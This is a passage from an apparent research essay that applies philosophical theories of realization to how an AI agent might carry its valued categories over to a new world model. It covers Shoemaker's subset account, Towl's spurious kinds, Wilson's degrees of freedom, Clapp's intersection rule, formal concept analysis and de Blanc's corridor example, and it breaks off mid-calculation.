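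Baysan's own repair requires the realizer to be more fundamental than what it realizes. Scarlet is supposed to be more fundamental than red, but being red and square presumably is not. Baysan gives no analysis of "more fundamental" and relies on intuitions that physicalists tend to share. The conjunction of believing that it is raining and having one's C-fibres fire might count as more fundamental than the belief. In case it does, Baysan suggests also requiring an explanatory connection between the realizer and what it realizes, but admits not knowing how to spell this out.

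Wilson mentions Baysan's repair as one option and adds another, which is to treat realized properties as determinables of their realizers. By definition, a determinate is not a determinable plus some independent property, so being red and square is not a determinate of being red. This repair is the neatest for colours but less convincing for pain, because it requires C-fibre firing to be a specific way of being in pain, as scarlet is a specific way of being red, and Baysan denies that it is.

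An agent doesn't need any of these repairs to decide what is red. Everything that is red and square is red, so counting the conjunction as a realizer doesn't let in anything that isn't red. Shoemaker's original ban would do more harm if Baysan is right about the leftover powers, because the agent would have to reject every realizer that has powers beyond those of the property it realizes, including C-fibre firing.

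## Which sets of causal powers define a genuine category?

Baysan's objection about leftover powers raises the more general question of whether any set of powers can define a property. C-fibre firing has six powers, A to F, which form 62 sets besides the empty set and the full one. Pain's set, {E, F}, is one of them, and {A, D} is another. Anything with A and D can drive a current through an electrode and slightly warm the surrounding tissue. C-fibre firing can do both, and a pacemaker battery probably can too, but hardly anyone would conclude that nerve fibres and batteries form a genuine kind.

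Towl argues that the subset account needs a further criterion to separate the sets of powers that define properties from the rest. Without one, every property with six powers would realize 62 others, and a property with ten would realize 1,022. Towl also asks us to pick two powers of a coffee cup at random, such as leaving a round impression in clay and looking ivory. No single property of the cup plausibly gives it both. Leaving a round impression and looking cylindrical probably do come from one property, the cup's shape, but the subset account gives no reason to treat the two pairs differently.

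Hofmann (2007), in *Causal powers, realization, and mental causation*, says that a reductionist view of properties and powers may have to face the "problem of the natural unity of properties." If being cylindrical is just having certain powers, it is hard to say what unites those powers. We can't answer that they all come from the shape, because on this view the shape is just the powers.

Shoemaker's idea that a property's powers form a self-contained set rules out some candidates. Suppose that nothing could have F without having E. Any set with F would then have to include E, which excludes 16 of the 62 sets, but {A, D} is still among the 46 that remain.

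### Salt, sugar and green glass

Towl calls a class a "spurious kind" if its members share some causal powers but don't form a genuine kind. An agent that valued such a spurious category would fail the second demand on a test, which is that it exclude gerrymandered classes.

Table salt and sugar both dissolve in water, but in different ways. A salt crystal consists of strongly bonded sodium and chloride ions, which water molecules can pull apart because they have a slight charge at each end. A sugar crystal consists of whole molecules, which water separates by forming hydrogen bonds with them, leaving each one intact. No science treats salt and sugar as one kind just because both dissolve, and Towl regards the similarity as a coincidence. We could invent a disjunctive property, being either salt or sugar, but naming the class would not give its members anything more in common.

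A holly leaf and a green glass bottle also share the power to look green. Chlorophyll in the leaf absorbs most other visible wavelengths and reflects green light. The glass blocks the other wavelengths and lets green light through.

We can't reliably learn about one member of these classes from another. Salt water conducts electricity, but sugar water hardly does. Kim made the same point about jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every green sample so far had been jadeite, we would have no reason to expect nephrite to be green.

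Calling the similarity between salt and sugar a coincidence is a little strong. Solubility is a legitimate chemical property, and a cook can use it to predict that neither substance will leave grit in a sauce. Whether a category is spurious seems to depend on what else we expect its members to share. An agent that values smooth sauces can safely treat salt and sugar alike, but one that values sweetness and defines sweet things as white crystals that dissolve will mistake salt for something sweet.

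One could reply that salt and sugar don't form a kind because they differ in so many other powers, and that a kind needs a whole cluster of powers. Towl thinks this only restates the problem, because we still have to explain why some clusters define kinds and others don't.

### Powers that occur together

Towl suggests that a set of powers defines a property if the powers tend to occur together, so that finding one is good evidence for the rest. If something looks spherical, we can expect it to leave a round impression in clay and to roll down a slope. Philosophers call such a cluster projectible, because what we learn from some cases carries over to new ones. The powers don't have to occur together every time, but the more reliably they do, the better our evidence that they come from a single property.

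If S is a cluster of this kind, R(S) contains every configuration that has all the powers in S, including configurations nobody has encountered. But if the clustering is loose, some members of the category will lack one of the powers and fail the test. We could relax the test. For a cluster of four powers, we might require at least three, so that five of the 16 possible combinations would qualify instead of one. But somebody would have to choose that threshold, much as somebody had to decide how near a near miss must be in Lewis's account.

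The criterion also cannot assess a set with only one power, because that power has no others to accompany. For example, solubility alone defined the class that contained salt and sugar. We could require at least two powers, but then no property with a single power would be genuine.

Which powers occur together depends on where we look. Suppose an agent examines 100 cases of C-fibre firing. All six powers occur together every time, so the agent has no reason to separate pain's powers from the rest, and if it put all six into S, the Martian would fail. It then examines 100 of the Martian's hydraulic states, which have E, F, G and H. The powers now fall into three groups:

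- {A, B, C, D}, found only in humans
- {E, F}, found in both
- {G, H}, found only in Martians

Within each group, any state that has one of the powers has all the others. The second group is pain's set, which is what we wanted. But the first consists of the leftover powers of C-fibre firing, and Shoemaker denied that such powers form a property. If the agent also examines 100 spinal reflexes, which have E but not F, the second group becomes less reliable, because only two thirds of the states with E will have F.

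A new world model makes the choice of sample harder, because it describes many configurations that have never existed. If the agent gave equal weight to all 64 combinations of the six powers, half of those with E would have F, and so would half of those without E. No power would then be evidence for any other. The clusters depend on which configurations actually occur, or could easily occur, so the agent needs to know this as well as what is possible.

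Besides frequencies, Towl asks for an explanation of why the powers occur together. A shared physical property would explain this, but so can a shared history. Natural selection has favoured certain powers in the wings of several species of bird, and the laws of aerodynamics limit the powers a wing could have. Neural networks trained on the same task can have similar abilities because of how people trained them, even if the number and arrangement of their connections differ. In an example that Towl takes from Gene Witmer, anything written after brainstorming is better than something written without it. If that is true of the term papers we have read so far, we can reasonably expect it to be true of an advertisement we read next.

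Requiring an explanation improves on counting cases, but it brings back the problem of how finely to describe things. Towl says that salt and sugar dissolve by different mechanisms. Yet both dissolve because of the slight charges on water molecules, which also produce the hydrogen bonds that separate the sugar molecules. Someone who described the mechanism loosely enough could say that salt and sugar share a power for the same reason.

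### Ranges of a single quantity

Determinables offer a more orderly way to select sets of powers. Schroer's *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* gives the example of having mass, which is a determinable of having a mass of exactly 2.5 grams. On the subset account, the powers of having mass are a proper subset of the powers of having that exact mass. In 2001 Shoemaker held that every realized property is a determinable whose realizers are its determinates, but by 2007 he regarded the determinable-determinate relation as only a special case of realization.

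We could exclude most arbitrary classes by allowing only determinables as valued categories, if determinables must be unbroken ranges of values. Suppose a quantity has ten exact values, in an order set by physics. They form 1,023 non-empty classes, but only 55 are unbroken ranges, such as the third value to the seventh. "The second value or the ninth" would not qualify. A range also covers values nobody has met, such as a new shade of red.

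We still have to choose among the 55 ranges, and sometimes we can use an effect to do so. Schroer describes a building that survives any earthquake below magnitude 5 and collapses in any other. If an earthquake of magnitude 5.4 destroys it, "magnitude 5 or greater" seems to fit the effect better than "magnitude 5.4", because the building would also have collapsed at 5.3 or 5.5. Shoemaker, following Stephen Yablo, holds that causes should be proportional to their effects in this way. The category of earthquakes that would destroy the building then has the realizer set {m : m ≥ 5}, where m is the magnitude.

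Brian McLaughlin suspects that proportionality only makes for good explanations and is not a requirement on causes. Schroer thinks we cannot settle this without asking what causation is, and considers two answers, using a distinction drawn by Ned Hall:

- On the first, an effect depends on its cause, in the sense that it would not have happened without it. In the closest possible situation without a 5.4 earthquake there is a slightly weaker or stronger one, and the building still collapses. The collapse therefore depends on there being an earthquake of 5 or greater, but not on its being exactly 5.4.
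- On the second, a cause produces its effect by passing something on to it, such as energy. The 5.4 earthquake supplied the energy, and it makes no difference what a weaker one would have done. Nothing disqualifies the exact magnitude as the cause.

Hall argues that we use both notions. Suppose Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot down Suzy, and Suzy goes on to bomb her target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, although nothing seems to pass from the shot to the bombing.

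The answer matters because Gillett and Rives apply Occam's razor to determinables too, and determinates seem to account for the powers of things on their own. According to Schroer, we would have reason to posit determinables if they caused something that their determinates did not, and they do if causation is dependence. But Schroer adds that this defeats the purpose of Shoemaker's account, because if causation is only dependence, an effect can depend on several things at once, and there was never a problem of mental and physical causes competing.

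An agent can use the range of magnitudes without choosing between the two views of causation, because an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would destroy the building on either view. But if another building stood until magnitude 6, its range would start at 6, so the agent has to specify which building and which effect it cares about.

A more serious limitation is that determinables help only with things that differ along a common scale. They help us classify an unfamiliar shade of red, which lies between shades we already know, but not a hydraulic nervous system, which doesn't lie between two kinds of C-fibre firing. A scale of pains will not help an agent that doesn't yet know which states are pains, even if, as Wilson argues, states such as being aware of a colour or a pain are typically determinable.

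### Losing degrees of freedom

Emery (2024), in *Metaphysical Emergence within Physics*, worries that Wilson's definition of Weak Emergence will not tell us when emergence occurs unless we first settle what powers are. Emery suspects that many philosophers of physics will want to avoid that debate. But Wilson has another version of the account that uses degrees of freedom, a concept physicists already work with. A system's degrees of freedom are the independent quantities needed to specify its state. Wilson counts only those on which the system's law-governed properties and behaviour depend.

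The method goes roughly as follows:

1. Count the degrees of freedom that the parts would have if nothing connected them.
2. Add the constraints that hold when the parts make up the whole.
3. Work out which of the original quantities the law-governed behaviour of the whole still depends on.
4. If at least one quantity has dropped out, the whole is weakly emergent, provided that it also depends on its parts in the way Wilson requires.

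When a constraint eliminates a quantity, the whole loses the powers associated with that quantity and so has only a proper subset of the powers of the underlying arrangement. The method therefore selects a set of powers by identifying which quantities the whole no longer depends on. Elimination is one of three effects a constraint can have, and the only one that meets the condition in step 4.

| Kind of loss | What happens to the quantity | Example |
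|---|---|---|
| Reduction | it keeps one fixed value | the height of a marble that can roll only on a tabletop |
| Restriction | it can vary, but only within limits | the height of a marble that cannot go below the floor |
| Elimination | the behaviour of the whole no longer depends on it | the arrangement of charges inside a metal sphere, for the sphere's electric field |

A rigid body shows how large a loss can be. As Ansys, a company that makes engineering software, explains, the distance between any two points on such a body stays constant whatever forces act on it. Suppose that N particles make up the body, with at least three of them not in a line. If they could move freely, we would need three position coordinates for each particle, or 3N altogether. Once the body is rigid, we need only

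- 3 coordinates for the first particle,
- 2 for the second, which has to be somewhere on a sphere around the first,
- 1 for the third, which has to be somewhere on a circle around the line through the first two, and
- none for the others, whose places relative to the first three never change.

The total is 6 for any N. If we ignore the atoms' vibrations, the count for a one-carat diamond with 10²² atoms falls from 3 × 10²² to 6.

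Although this loss is large, it is a reduction and not an elimination. We could describe the free particles by 6 coordinates for the group as a whole and 3N − 6 for the particles' positions relative to one another. Rigidity fixes the 3N − 6 coordinates, but the body's behaviour still depends on their values. For example, a rod and a ball of the same mass will usually spin at different rates after the same twist, because their particles lie at different distances from the axis. Counting degrees of freedom does not reveal this dependence. The rough definition that Emery quotes from Wilson requires a whole to need strictly fewer degrees of freedom than its parts, and a body could seem to meet that condition merely by being rigid.

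Wilson's example of a genuine elimination, which Emery also quotes, is a spherical conductor. The electric field of a collection of free charged particles depends on all of them, but the conductor's field depends only on the charges at its surface. Quantum spin is another example, because we can predict a baseball's flight with Newton's laws without knowing the spins of its particles.

Eliminations can exclude a huge number of gerrymandered classes. Suppose each configuration has eight two-valued quantities, and the behaviour of the whole depends on only two of them. The 256 configurations then fall into four groups of 64, and the members of each group behave alike. If a category has to include or exclude each group as a whole, only 2⁴ = 16 classes are possible. Without that rule there would be 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. In the conductor example, the realizer set of a given field contains every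 arrangement with the right charges at the surface, including arrangements no one has ever made.

In physics, systems with very different microscopic structures can behave in the same way near critical points, such as the temperature at which a heated magnet loses its magnetism. Wilson argues that such systems are weakly emergent because their behaviour no longer depends on some of the microscopic quantities. Morrison and Lamb object that these systems have additional degrees of freedom, because new quantities called order parameters emerge near a critical point. Wilson replies that the systems have also lost some of their parts' degrees of freedom. This reply seems sufficient, since the microscopic differences between the systems still don't affect the shared behaviour. Salt and sugar in water are a much weaker example, because the details of how each dissolves remain important in chemistry.

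Even so, the method leaves several choices open. The agent still has to pick one of the 16 classes in the example. The behaviour of a gas may depend on only a few quantities, including temperature, but the laws of heat don't determine where cool ends and warm begins. Which quantities we can ignore also depends on which behaviour we consider. The inside of the metal sphere affects its weight but not its electric field.

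Emery also asks when a quantity counts as eliminated. We can predict that a coffee mug will stay on the table without knowing the position and momentum of every particle in it. Yet the laws governing those particles allow an extremely small chance that the mug will float around the room. If a low probability is enough for elimination, then emergence comes in degrees, and a school bus is more emergent than a mug because its particles are even less likely to make it float. An agent would have to decide how low the probability must be.

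The method may not apply to every valued category, because Wilson's definition covers only law-governed behaviour. Emery infers this restriction partly because Wilson defends a weakly emergent kind of free choice without counting degrees of freedom. Emery suggests also counting the quantities that explain a thing's behaviour when no law does. This might extend the method to money, for example, but people who want different things explained will count different quantities.

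The number of degrees of freedom also depends on what we take as the lower level. Two entangled particles might each have a 0.5 chance of having spin up but never have the same spin. Describing the particles one at a time misses this connection, so the pair seems to need more degrees of freedom than its members do. That looks like Strong Emergence, but Emery points out that we could instead treat the pair as the base and say that the single particles weakly emerge from it. In Bohmian mechanics, an interpretation of quantum theory, a particle's initial position and wavefunction, together with the laws, explain everything it does, so it is unclear whether spin was ever a degree of freedom that a baseball could lose.

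### What natural selection has favoured

In Bellazzi's example of vitamin B12, evolution indirectly selected the powers behind the vitamin's functions in the body, which Wilson says include helping to make DNA, RNA and blood cells. Each of the vitamin's four forms, or vitamers, also has many chemical powers unrelated to these functions.

Choosing powers this way gives an attractive realizer set. If S contains the selected powers, R(S) includes all four vitamers, and it would also include a fifth molecule with the same powers if a chemist made one. Evolution is needed only to choose S, so a new molecule need not share the vitamers' history. This test is less strict than the view of biological functions that excluded artificial hearts.

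The case also shows that one structure can have several functions. Let S₁ be the set of powers needed for making DNA and S₂ the set needed for making blood cells. All four vitamers belong to both R(S₁) and R(S₂), but a new molecule might belong to only one. Natural selection favoured both sets, so selection history does not determine whether that molecule should count as vitamin B12. Wilson argues that such cases are a problem for reductionists, who identify each higher-level feature with some lower-level one. If one structure determines several functions, it can't be identical to just one of them, because that would leave the others unexplained.

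Wilson gives two answers to the question of which sets of powers define genuine features. In the first, constraints that hold at a given time eliminate some degrees of freedom. In the second, selection over many generations picks out some powers. Because the two are so different, Wilson doubts that we should expect a unified explanation of which higher-level features exist. This is plausible, but inconvenient for an agent that wants one rule, because the agent would need some way to choose if constraints and selection picked out different powers for the same category.

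Appealing to natural selection doesn't help us decide which causal powers define hardness or temperature. Even for living things, the effects that selection has favoured may not be the ones an agent values. Selection has presumably favoured pain because it helps animals survive, but someone who cares about pain may care much more about how it feels.

### Leaving the choice to the sciences

Apart from these two answers, Wilson largely leaves it to scientists to discover which features, with which powers, make sense of the natural world. An agent could likewise let S be whatever set of powers the relevant science uses. This has the advantage that sciences such as mineralogy were not designed to make the agent's plans easier.

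Towl agrees that science is broadly the right guide but sees a difficulty. Kim and Fodor both think that scientists sort things into kinds by their causal powers. If causal powers were the only criterion, scientists would have no reason to prefer one set of powers to another, so they must be using a further criterion, which we still don't know. The criterion can't be that a set appears in many explanations, because phlogiston, a substance that chemists once used to explain burning, appeared in many explanations and did not exist.

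The policy will also leave many valued categories undefined. Physicists can measure a room's temperature but not whether it is cosy, and no science studies heirlooms. An agent that has just changed its world model might also have an excellent new physics long before anyone has worked out the corresponding chemistry and biology, the sciences most likely to show which things are hard or in pain.

### Are there only similarities?

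Some philosophers would say that there are no genuine higher-level categories. John Heil suggests that we apply the predicate "red" to things whose lower-level properties are similar, though not exactly alike, and that the predicate does not refer to a higher-level property. He is partly motivated by Kim's exclusion problem, since higher-level properties that do not exist cannot compete with physical causes. Alyssa Ney objects that the definition of Weak Emergence does not rule out such a view, on which higher-level features are only useful abstractions.

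Wilson concedes Ney's point but denies that it matters. The special sciences have their own classifications and laws, and a tree appears to be one stable thing although its particles constantly change. Wilson thinks that such appearances put the burden of proof on the anti-realist, and that the exclusion problem does not meet this burden because subset theorists can answer it. Wilson adds that even if "red" tracks inexact similarities, redness could still exist, because the similarities might themselves be higher-level features.

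This is a fair answer to Heil, but it does little to help an agent tell spurious categories from genuine ones. Salt and sugar are also inexactly similar, so if any such similarity might be a higher-level feature, the class of salt and sugar may be as genuine as the class of red things.

Towl's argument makes it harder to reject higher-level properties altogether. Let U be the property defined by the set of all the powers a thing has at one moment. Only things that are as similar as possible share U. The powers of having a certain mass are a subset of the powers of U. If pain is unreal because it adds nothing to C-fibre firing, then mass should be unreal because it adds nothing to U. Towl infers that any good defence of physical properties may well work for pain too. That seems optimistic, since mass figures in laws that apply to an enormous range of things, and we may never find comparable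 laws about pain. But the argument shows that physicists, too, have to select some sets of powers and ignore others.

If Heil is right, an agent can still sort configurations by their similarity to a known example K₀. Its realizer set would be

{K : d(K, K₀) ≤ t},

where d measures how different two configurations are and t is the largest difference allowed. The agent must then choose d, K₀ and t. Suppose that ten shades run in equal steps from red to orange, and that two shades count as similar if they are at most two steps apart. If the first shade is the example, three shades are red. If the second is the example, four are. If a shade only has to be similar to another shade that already counts as red, all ten are red. The similarities between the shades are the same in all three cases, so they give the agent no reason to prefer one of these answers.

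## Can the defining powers be recovered from known examples?

An agent that judges cases by their similarity to a single known example has to choose a similarity measure and a threshold. If it has several agreed examples, it can avoid both choices by asking which causal powers they all have. It could then use those powers as S, even if no one has written down what defines the category.

Clapp (2001), in *Disjunctive Properties*, offers a principle that works in this way. A disjunctive property is one that a thing has by having one property or another, such as being jadeite or nephrite. The properties on either side of the "or" are its disjuncts. Clapp proposes that a disjunctive property is genuine when its disjuncts share causal powers, and that its own powers are the ones they share:

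Pow(P₁ or P₂) = Pow(P₁) ∩ Pow(P₂).

The symbol ∩ stands for the intersection of two sets, which contains whatever belongs to both. For any set E of agreed examples, let S(E) be the intersection of the examples' sets of powers. The agent can then apply the subset test with S(E) as the defining set.

### Two mugs, two cups and a bucket

The following example is not Clapp's. Suppose an agent values mugs, and consider only six powers:

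- a: hold water
- b: let a person drink with one hand
- c: keep a cupful of tea hot for ten minutes
- d: knock in a tent peg
- e: cut someone if it shatters
- f: fuel a campfire

P₁ and P₂ now stand for mugs instead of states of pain.

| Thing | Powers |
|---|---|
| P₁, an insulated steel mug | a, b, c, d |
| P₂, a thick ceramic mug | a, b, c, e |
| P₃, a thin paper cup | a, b, f |
| P₄, an oak bucket | a, d, f |
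| P₅, a foam cup | a, b, c, f |

The bucket lacks c because a cupful of tea spreads thinly over its base and cools quickly.

If the agreed examples are the steel mug and the ceramic mug, the shared powers are {a, b, c}. The foam cup has all three, so it counts as a mug even if the agent has never seen one. The paper cup fails because it lacks c, and the bucket fails because it lacks b and c. Nobody had to decide any of these three cases separately. If the agent adds the foam cup to its examples, the shared powers are still {a, b, c}. The same is true for anything else that passes the test, so the order in which the agent meets such things doesn't matter.

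Clapp's condition for a genuine property is easy to meet. An apple and an alligator can both tip a scale, so being one or the other would presumably be a genuine property. But the intersection rule returns the class of everything that has the powers they share, which probably includes pears, not just apples and alligators. The rule therefore excludes many gerrymandered classes, although it doesn't establish whether the class it returns is worth valuing.

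### How much can one example change?

If somebody persuades the agent that the paper cup is also a mug, the shared powers shrink to {a, b}. If the agent then accepts the bucket as a mug too, only {a} is left.

| Agreed examples | Shared powers | Things that pass |
|---|---|---|
| P₁, P₂ | a, b, c | P₁, P₂, P₅ |
| P₁, P₂, P₃ | a, b | P₁, P₂, P₃, P₅ |
| P₁, P₂, P₃, P₄ | a | all five |
| P₁, P₂, P₄ | a | all five |

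As the last row shows, the bucket has this effect even without the paper cup. A bathtub also holds water, so it would now count as a mug. In general, further examples can widen the category but never narrow it:

if E ⊆ E′, then S(E′) ⊆ S(E), and so R(S(E)) ⊆ R(S(E′)).

This makes the rule easy to abuse. Someone who wants the agent to value bathtubs only has to get the bucket accepted as a mug, and can argue for that without mentioning bathtubs.

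We could protect the rule against a single mistake by keeping the powers that most examples have. At least three of the first four things have a and b, so S would be {a, b}, and the bucket would fail even though it was one of the examples. That result is good only if the bucket was a mistake. We would also have to choose how many examples must have a power for us to keep it.

Examples that are too similar cause the opposite problem, just as an agent that had studied only C-fibres would have rejected the Martian. Two insulated steel mugs also share d, the power to knock in a tent peg. More varied examples would remove such accidental powers. Suppose there are 100 irrelevant powers, and each example independently has a 50 percent chance of having each one. On average, about three irrelevant powers remain after five examples, and only about 0.1 after ten. But if 2 percent of the examples are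 mistakes, the chance of at least one mistake is 18 percent with ten examples and 64 percent with fifty, so ten would be better here. Real examples are seldom independent, however, so even a long list can leave accidental powers in S.

### Describing the examples

The intersection also depends on how we describe the powers, and one of Shoemaker's cases shows how badly this can go wrong. Brian McLaughlin discusses it in his 2009 review of Shoemaker's *Physical Realization* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The belief that it is raining makes a person take an umbrella if the person also wants to keep dry and believes that umbrellas keep off rain. In one kind of creature, the physical state that realizes the belief that it is raining produces this behaviour by combining with the states that realize the desire and the other belief. In another kind, different physical states combine to produce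 the same behaviour.

McLaughlin objects that on Shoemaker's definition neither state could then realize the belief. The belief would have the power to cause umbrella-taking in combination with the first creature's other states, and also the power to cause it in combination with the second's, but each candidate realizer has only one of these powers.

If we start from the two states as examples and take the intersection of their powers, the problem is reversed. When we describe those powers in terms of the states' physical partners, the two states may share no relevant power, which would leave S empty and let everything pass. They do share a power if we describe it as causing the creature to take an umbrella in combination with a desire to keep dry. But the agent must then know which of the second creature's states is that desire. If it has only examples of desires, it will have to recover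 beliefs and desires together, much as Lewis's detective introduced three conspirators at once.

Too much detail about a single example can also remove a power that matters, as with the paralytic's damaged nerves. In McLaughlin's example, being a struck match includes the power to light if dry, but being a struck wet match does not. If an agent recorded one of its sample matches as wet, S would no longer include this power, and a toothpick might then pass as a match.

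### Closed sets

The intersection rule returns one set of powers, but other sets would also admit all the examples. Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that Rudolf Wille introduced in the 1980s, gives us a way to find them. It begins with a table of things and their features, such as the table of mugs and cups, and applies the following procedure:

1. Choose a set of powers T.
2. Find everything in the table that has all the powers in T.
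3. List every power that those things share.

T is closed if the procedure returns T itself. For example, {c} is not closed, because the three things that keep tea hot also hold water and let a person drink with one hand. The procedure therefore turns {c} into {a, b, c}, which is closed because repeating the procedure adds nothing.

Of the 63 non-empty sets of the six powers, only 11 are closed. One contains all six powers, and nothing in the table has them all. The other ten each define a different class, out of the 31 possible non-empty classes of the five things. No set of powers picks out just the ceramic mug and the paper cup, because the steel mug and the foam cup also have every power those two share. A closed set can also define a rather odd category, as {a, d} does by picking out the steel mug and the bucket, which both hold water and knock in tent pegs.

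Three of the ten classes contain both of the original examples. Their defining sets are {a, b, c}, {a, b} and {a}, and the intersection rule always gives the set with the most powers, which defines the narrowest class. This is cautious because it keeps the agent from spending effort on bathtubs, but the two examples are no evidence that people meant to exclude paper cups.

Counterexamples provide some of that evidence. If the agent learns that the paper cup is not a mug, only {a, b, c} remains. If it learns only that the bucket is not a mug, {a, b} is still possible. No set of these six powers can define a category that includes the steel mug and the paper cup but excludes the foam cup, because the foam cup has both of the powers that the other two share. If someone classifies the three objects this way, either one of those judgements is mistaken or the category depends on something missing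 from the table.

Adding configurations to the table can create new closed sets but cannot remove old ones. For example, a tea cosy keeps tea hot and it burns, but it doesn't hold water. If we add it, {c} becomes closed, but the powers that the steel and ceramic mugs share remain {a, b, c}. This stability is an advantage over Towl's clusters, which could change whenever the agent looked at a different sample. The intersection depends only on the agreed examples and on which powers we record.

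### Is the category just a disjunction?

So far we have used realizers to find the powers of a category. A reductionist may suggest that the category is the disjunction of its realizers, as in the earlier proposal that pain is the human, reptile, or Martian state. In *Multiple-Realizability, Explanation and the Disjunctive Move*, Jaworski explains that such a disjunction could be enough for a reduction even if pain doesn't coincide with any one physical type. Jaworski also observes that anti-reductionists are confident that this move fails, but that their arguments often have shortcomings.

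A disjunctive description is not in itself a sign that a category is spurious. In a passage that Towl quotes, Kim points out that being an African emerald or a non-African emerald is just being an emerald. The same is true of mugs if we list every possible realizer. Eight combinations of the six powers contain a, b and c, so having one of those eight combinations is just having a, b and c. If there were 100 powers besides a, b and c instead of three, the list would have about 10³⁰ entries.

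The list of realizers might even be endless. Kim quotes Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer, who allow that a psychological property could have infinitely many physical realizers and some non-physical ones too. If there are non-physical realizers, the complete disjunction would not be wholly physical. An agent needs only the entries that its world model can describe, but it must apply the test to find them. Listing only the realizers it already knows is easier, but can leave some out, as "steel mug or ceramic mug" leaves out the foam cup.

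According to McLaughlin's review, Shoemaker held that a multiply realizable property necessarily coincides with the disjunction of all its possible realizers and is "arguably identical" with it. McLaughlin infers that Shoemaker was a type physicalist after all, who disagreed with earlier identity theorists only about which physical properties mental properties are. McLaughlin adds that the 2007 definition of realization doesn't support the identity, since its backward-looking clause allows a realizer, and therefore the disjunction, to occur without the realized property. This objection has less force against an account that uses only forward-looking powers, as long as everything with pain's powers is in pain.

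Wilson argues that identifying a realized feature with the disjunction of its realizers conflicts with the requirement that the feature have only some of its realizer's token powers. On the usual understanding, a disjunctive property occurs whenever one of its disjuncts does, and its occurrence is nothing more than the occurrence of that disjunct. So when Anna's C-fibres fire, the occurrence of "C-fibre firing or the Martian state" is presumably just the firing, with all six of its powers. Anna's pain is supposed to have only two of those powers, so it cannot be the disjunction.

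The conflict seems real, but it doesn't settle which side is wrong. A reductionist can say that Anna's pain has all six powers and therefore doesn't meet Wilson's condition. Another reply is to follow Clapp and give the disjunctive property only the two powers that its disjuncts share. That removes the conflict, but Clapp also holds that anything with all of a property's powers has the property, so the foam cup would be a steel mug or a ceramic mug, although it is neither. A property like that is no longer a disjunction in the usual sense, and it would be clearer to describe it by its powers.

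A reductionist can also avoid disjunctions. In *Subset Realization and Physical Identification*, Morris (2011) examines whether the subset account leads us to identify realized properties with physical ones. Every power of pain is also a power of C-fibre firing, and so seems to be a physical power. If a property with only physical powers is a physical property, then pain is one. Kim had suggested that systems can differ in some physical respects and be alike in others, and Morris notes that the subset account offers one way to make this idea precise. On this view, Anna and the Martian share a physical property that gives each of them the powers E and F.

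Towl raises the same worry and sketches two replies. One is to accept that pain is physical but deny that it is among the properties that neuroscience picks out. The other is to reserve the word "physical" for properties with more powers than any mental property has. The first reply is reasonable. The second needs considerable defence, since it isn't obvious that having mass gives a thing more powers than being in pain does.

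A third reply distinguishes physical properties from properties merely acceptable to a physicalist. Morris answers that the powers of the merely acceptable properties would have to be ones we cannot characterize in distinctively physical terms. That would be awkward for Wilson, who identifies pain's token powers with some of its realizer's powers.

Wilson's account of levels offers a better answer. On one of the two approaches she describes, a consequence of a level's laws belongs to that level only if those laws can take it as input. The laws that govern neurons presumably require much more information about Anna than that she is in a state with E and F, so her pain could follow from the neural facts without being a neural feature. Morris and Wilson would still agree on how to classify Anna, the Martian and the spinal reflex if both accepted that E and F are the powers of pain.

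## What does the test decide when two world models are compared?

An agent that replaces its world model starts with two models, not a table of mugs and their powers. Each model describes what would happen after any action. De Blanc devised a way to choose a translation map from this information alone, and tried it on a corridor small enough for us to check every step. We can run the subset test on the same corridor and compare the results.

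### Four cells that turn out to be five

The agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays in place if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc finds it most plausible that the agent should still stand at the right end. At a stretch, he would accept standing one cell short of it, because the corridor is longer than expected.

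Call the old states left end, left middle, right middle and right end, and number the new cells from 1 to 5. Besides requiring that labels make no difference, de Blanc wants the translation map φ to be nearly an isomorphism (an exact one-to-one match of structure) whenever the models are nearly isomorphic. His reason is that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble each other. He therefore adds a second map ψ, which goes from the old states back to the new ones, and looks for a pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other:

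- Translate a new state into the old model, make a move there, and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same result as making the move in the new model.
- The same should hold in the other direction, starting from an old state.
- A state and its translation should lead the agent to expect nearly the same observation.

To measure "nearly", he uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a true probability distribution p with an approximation q:

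D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

It is zero when the two agree, and it grows without limit as q gives less and less probability to something that really can happen. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the matrices of transition probabilities for a move x in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be the matrices of observation probabilities. The best maps are those that minimize

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

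where each D adds up the divergences for all the starting states. The last two terms follow de Blanc's verbal description. His printed formula has an extra map in each of them, which leaves matrices of the wrong size to multiply.

His program started from random maps and improved them by hill climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that help. It found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves. The best map from ten runs was this one:

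| New cell | Old state | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left end | 0 |
| 2 | left middle | 0 |
| 3 | left middle (0.503) or right middle (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | right middle | 0 |
| 5 | right end | 1 |

The agent therefore goes to the right end, as we would hope. The method splits cell 3 between the left middle and the right middle because matching it to either one alone causes errors. If cell 3 were the left middle, the old model would predict that a step left leads to the left end, when it really leads to cell 2. If it were the right middle, a step right would produce a similar error. Even with the split, the true result of a step left from cell 3 has a probability of only about 0.35, which adds 1.04 to the score. For a step left from the right end, the probability is 0.715, which adds 0.34.

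The utility function plays no part in choosing φ, so the agent cannot pick a map because it gives a convenient result. This is an advantage over a test that requires somebody to write down S. However, it also means that a mistake about the one valued state counts no more than a mistake about any other. Because there are local optima, two agents with the same pair of models could also end up with different maps, and so with different values. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

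### Running the subset test on the corridor

There seems to be very little published work that applies theories of realization to the translation of an agent's values, and the calculation that follows is not de Blanc's. To run the subset test, we have to say what causal powers a cell has. A natural choice is to count what the agent would observe after each sequence of moves. For a state s, let

Powₖ(s) = {(w, o) : w is a sequence of at most k moves, and starting from s it leads to the observation o}.

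For example, the old right end has the power (left, neither end), because after one step left the agent sees neither end. For each old state, we take S to be all of Powₖ for that state. Both models are deterministic, so each sequence leads to exactly one observation. A cell therefore has all the powers in S only if it agrees with the old state on every sequence. Unlike the Martian, a cell can't have extra powers, because S covers everything the agent can do in k moves.

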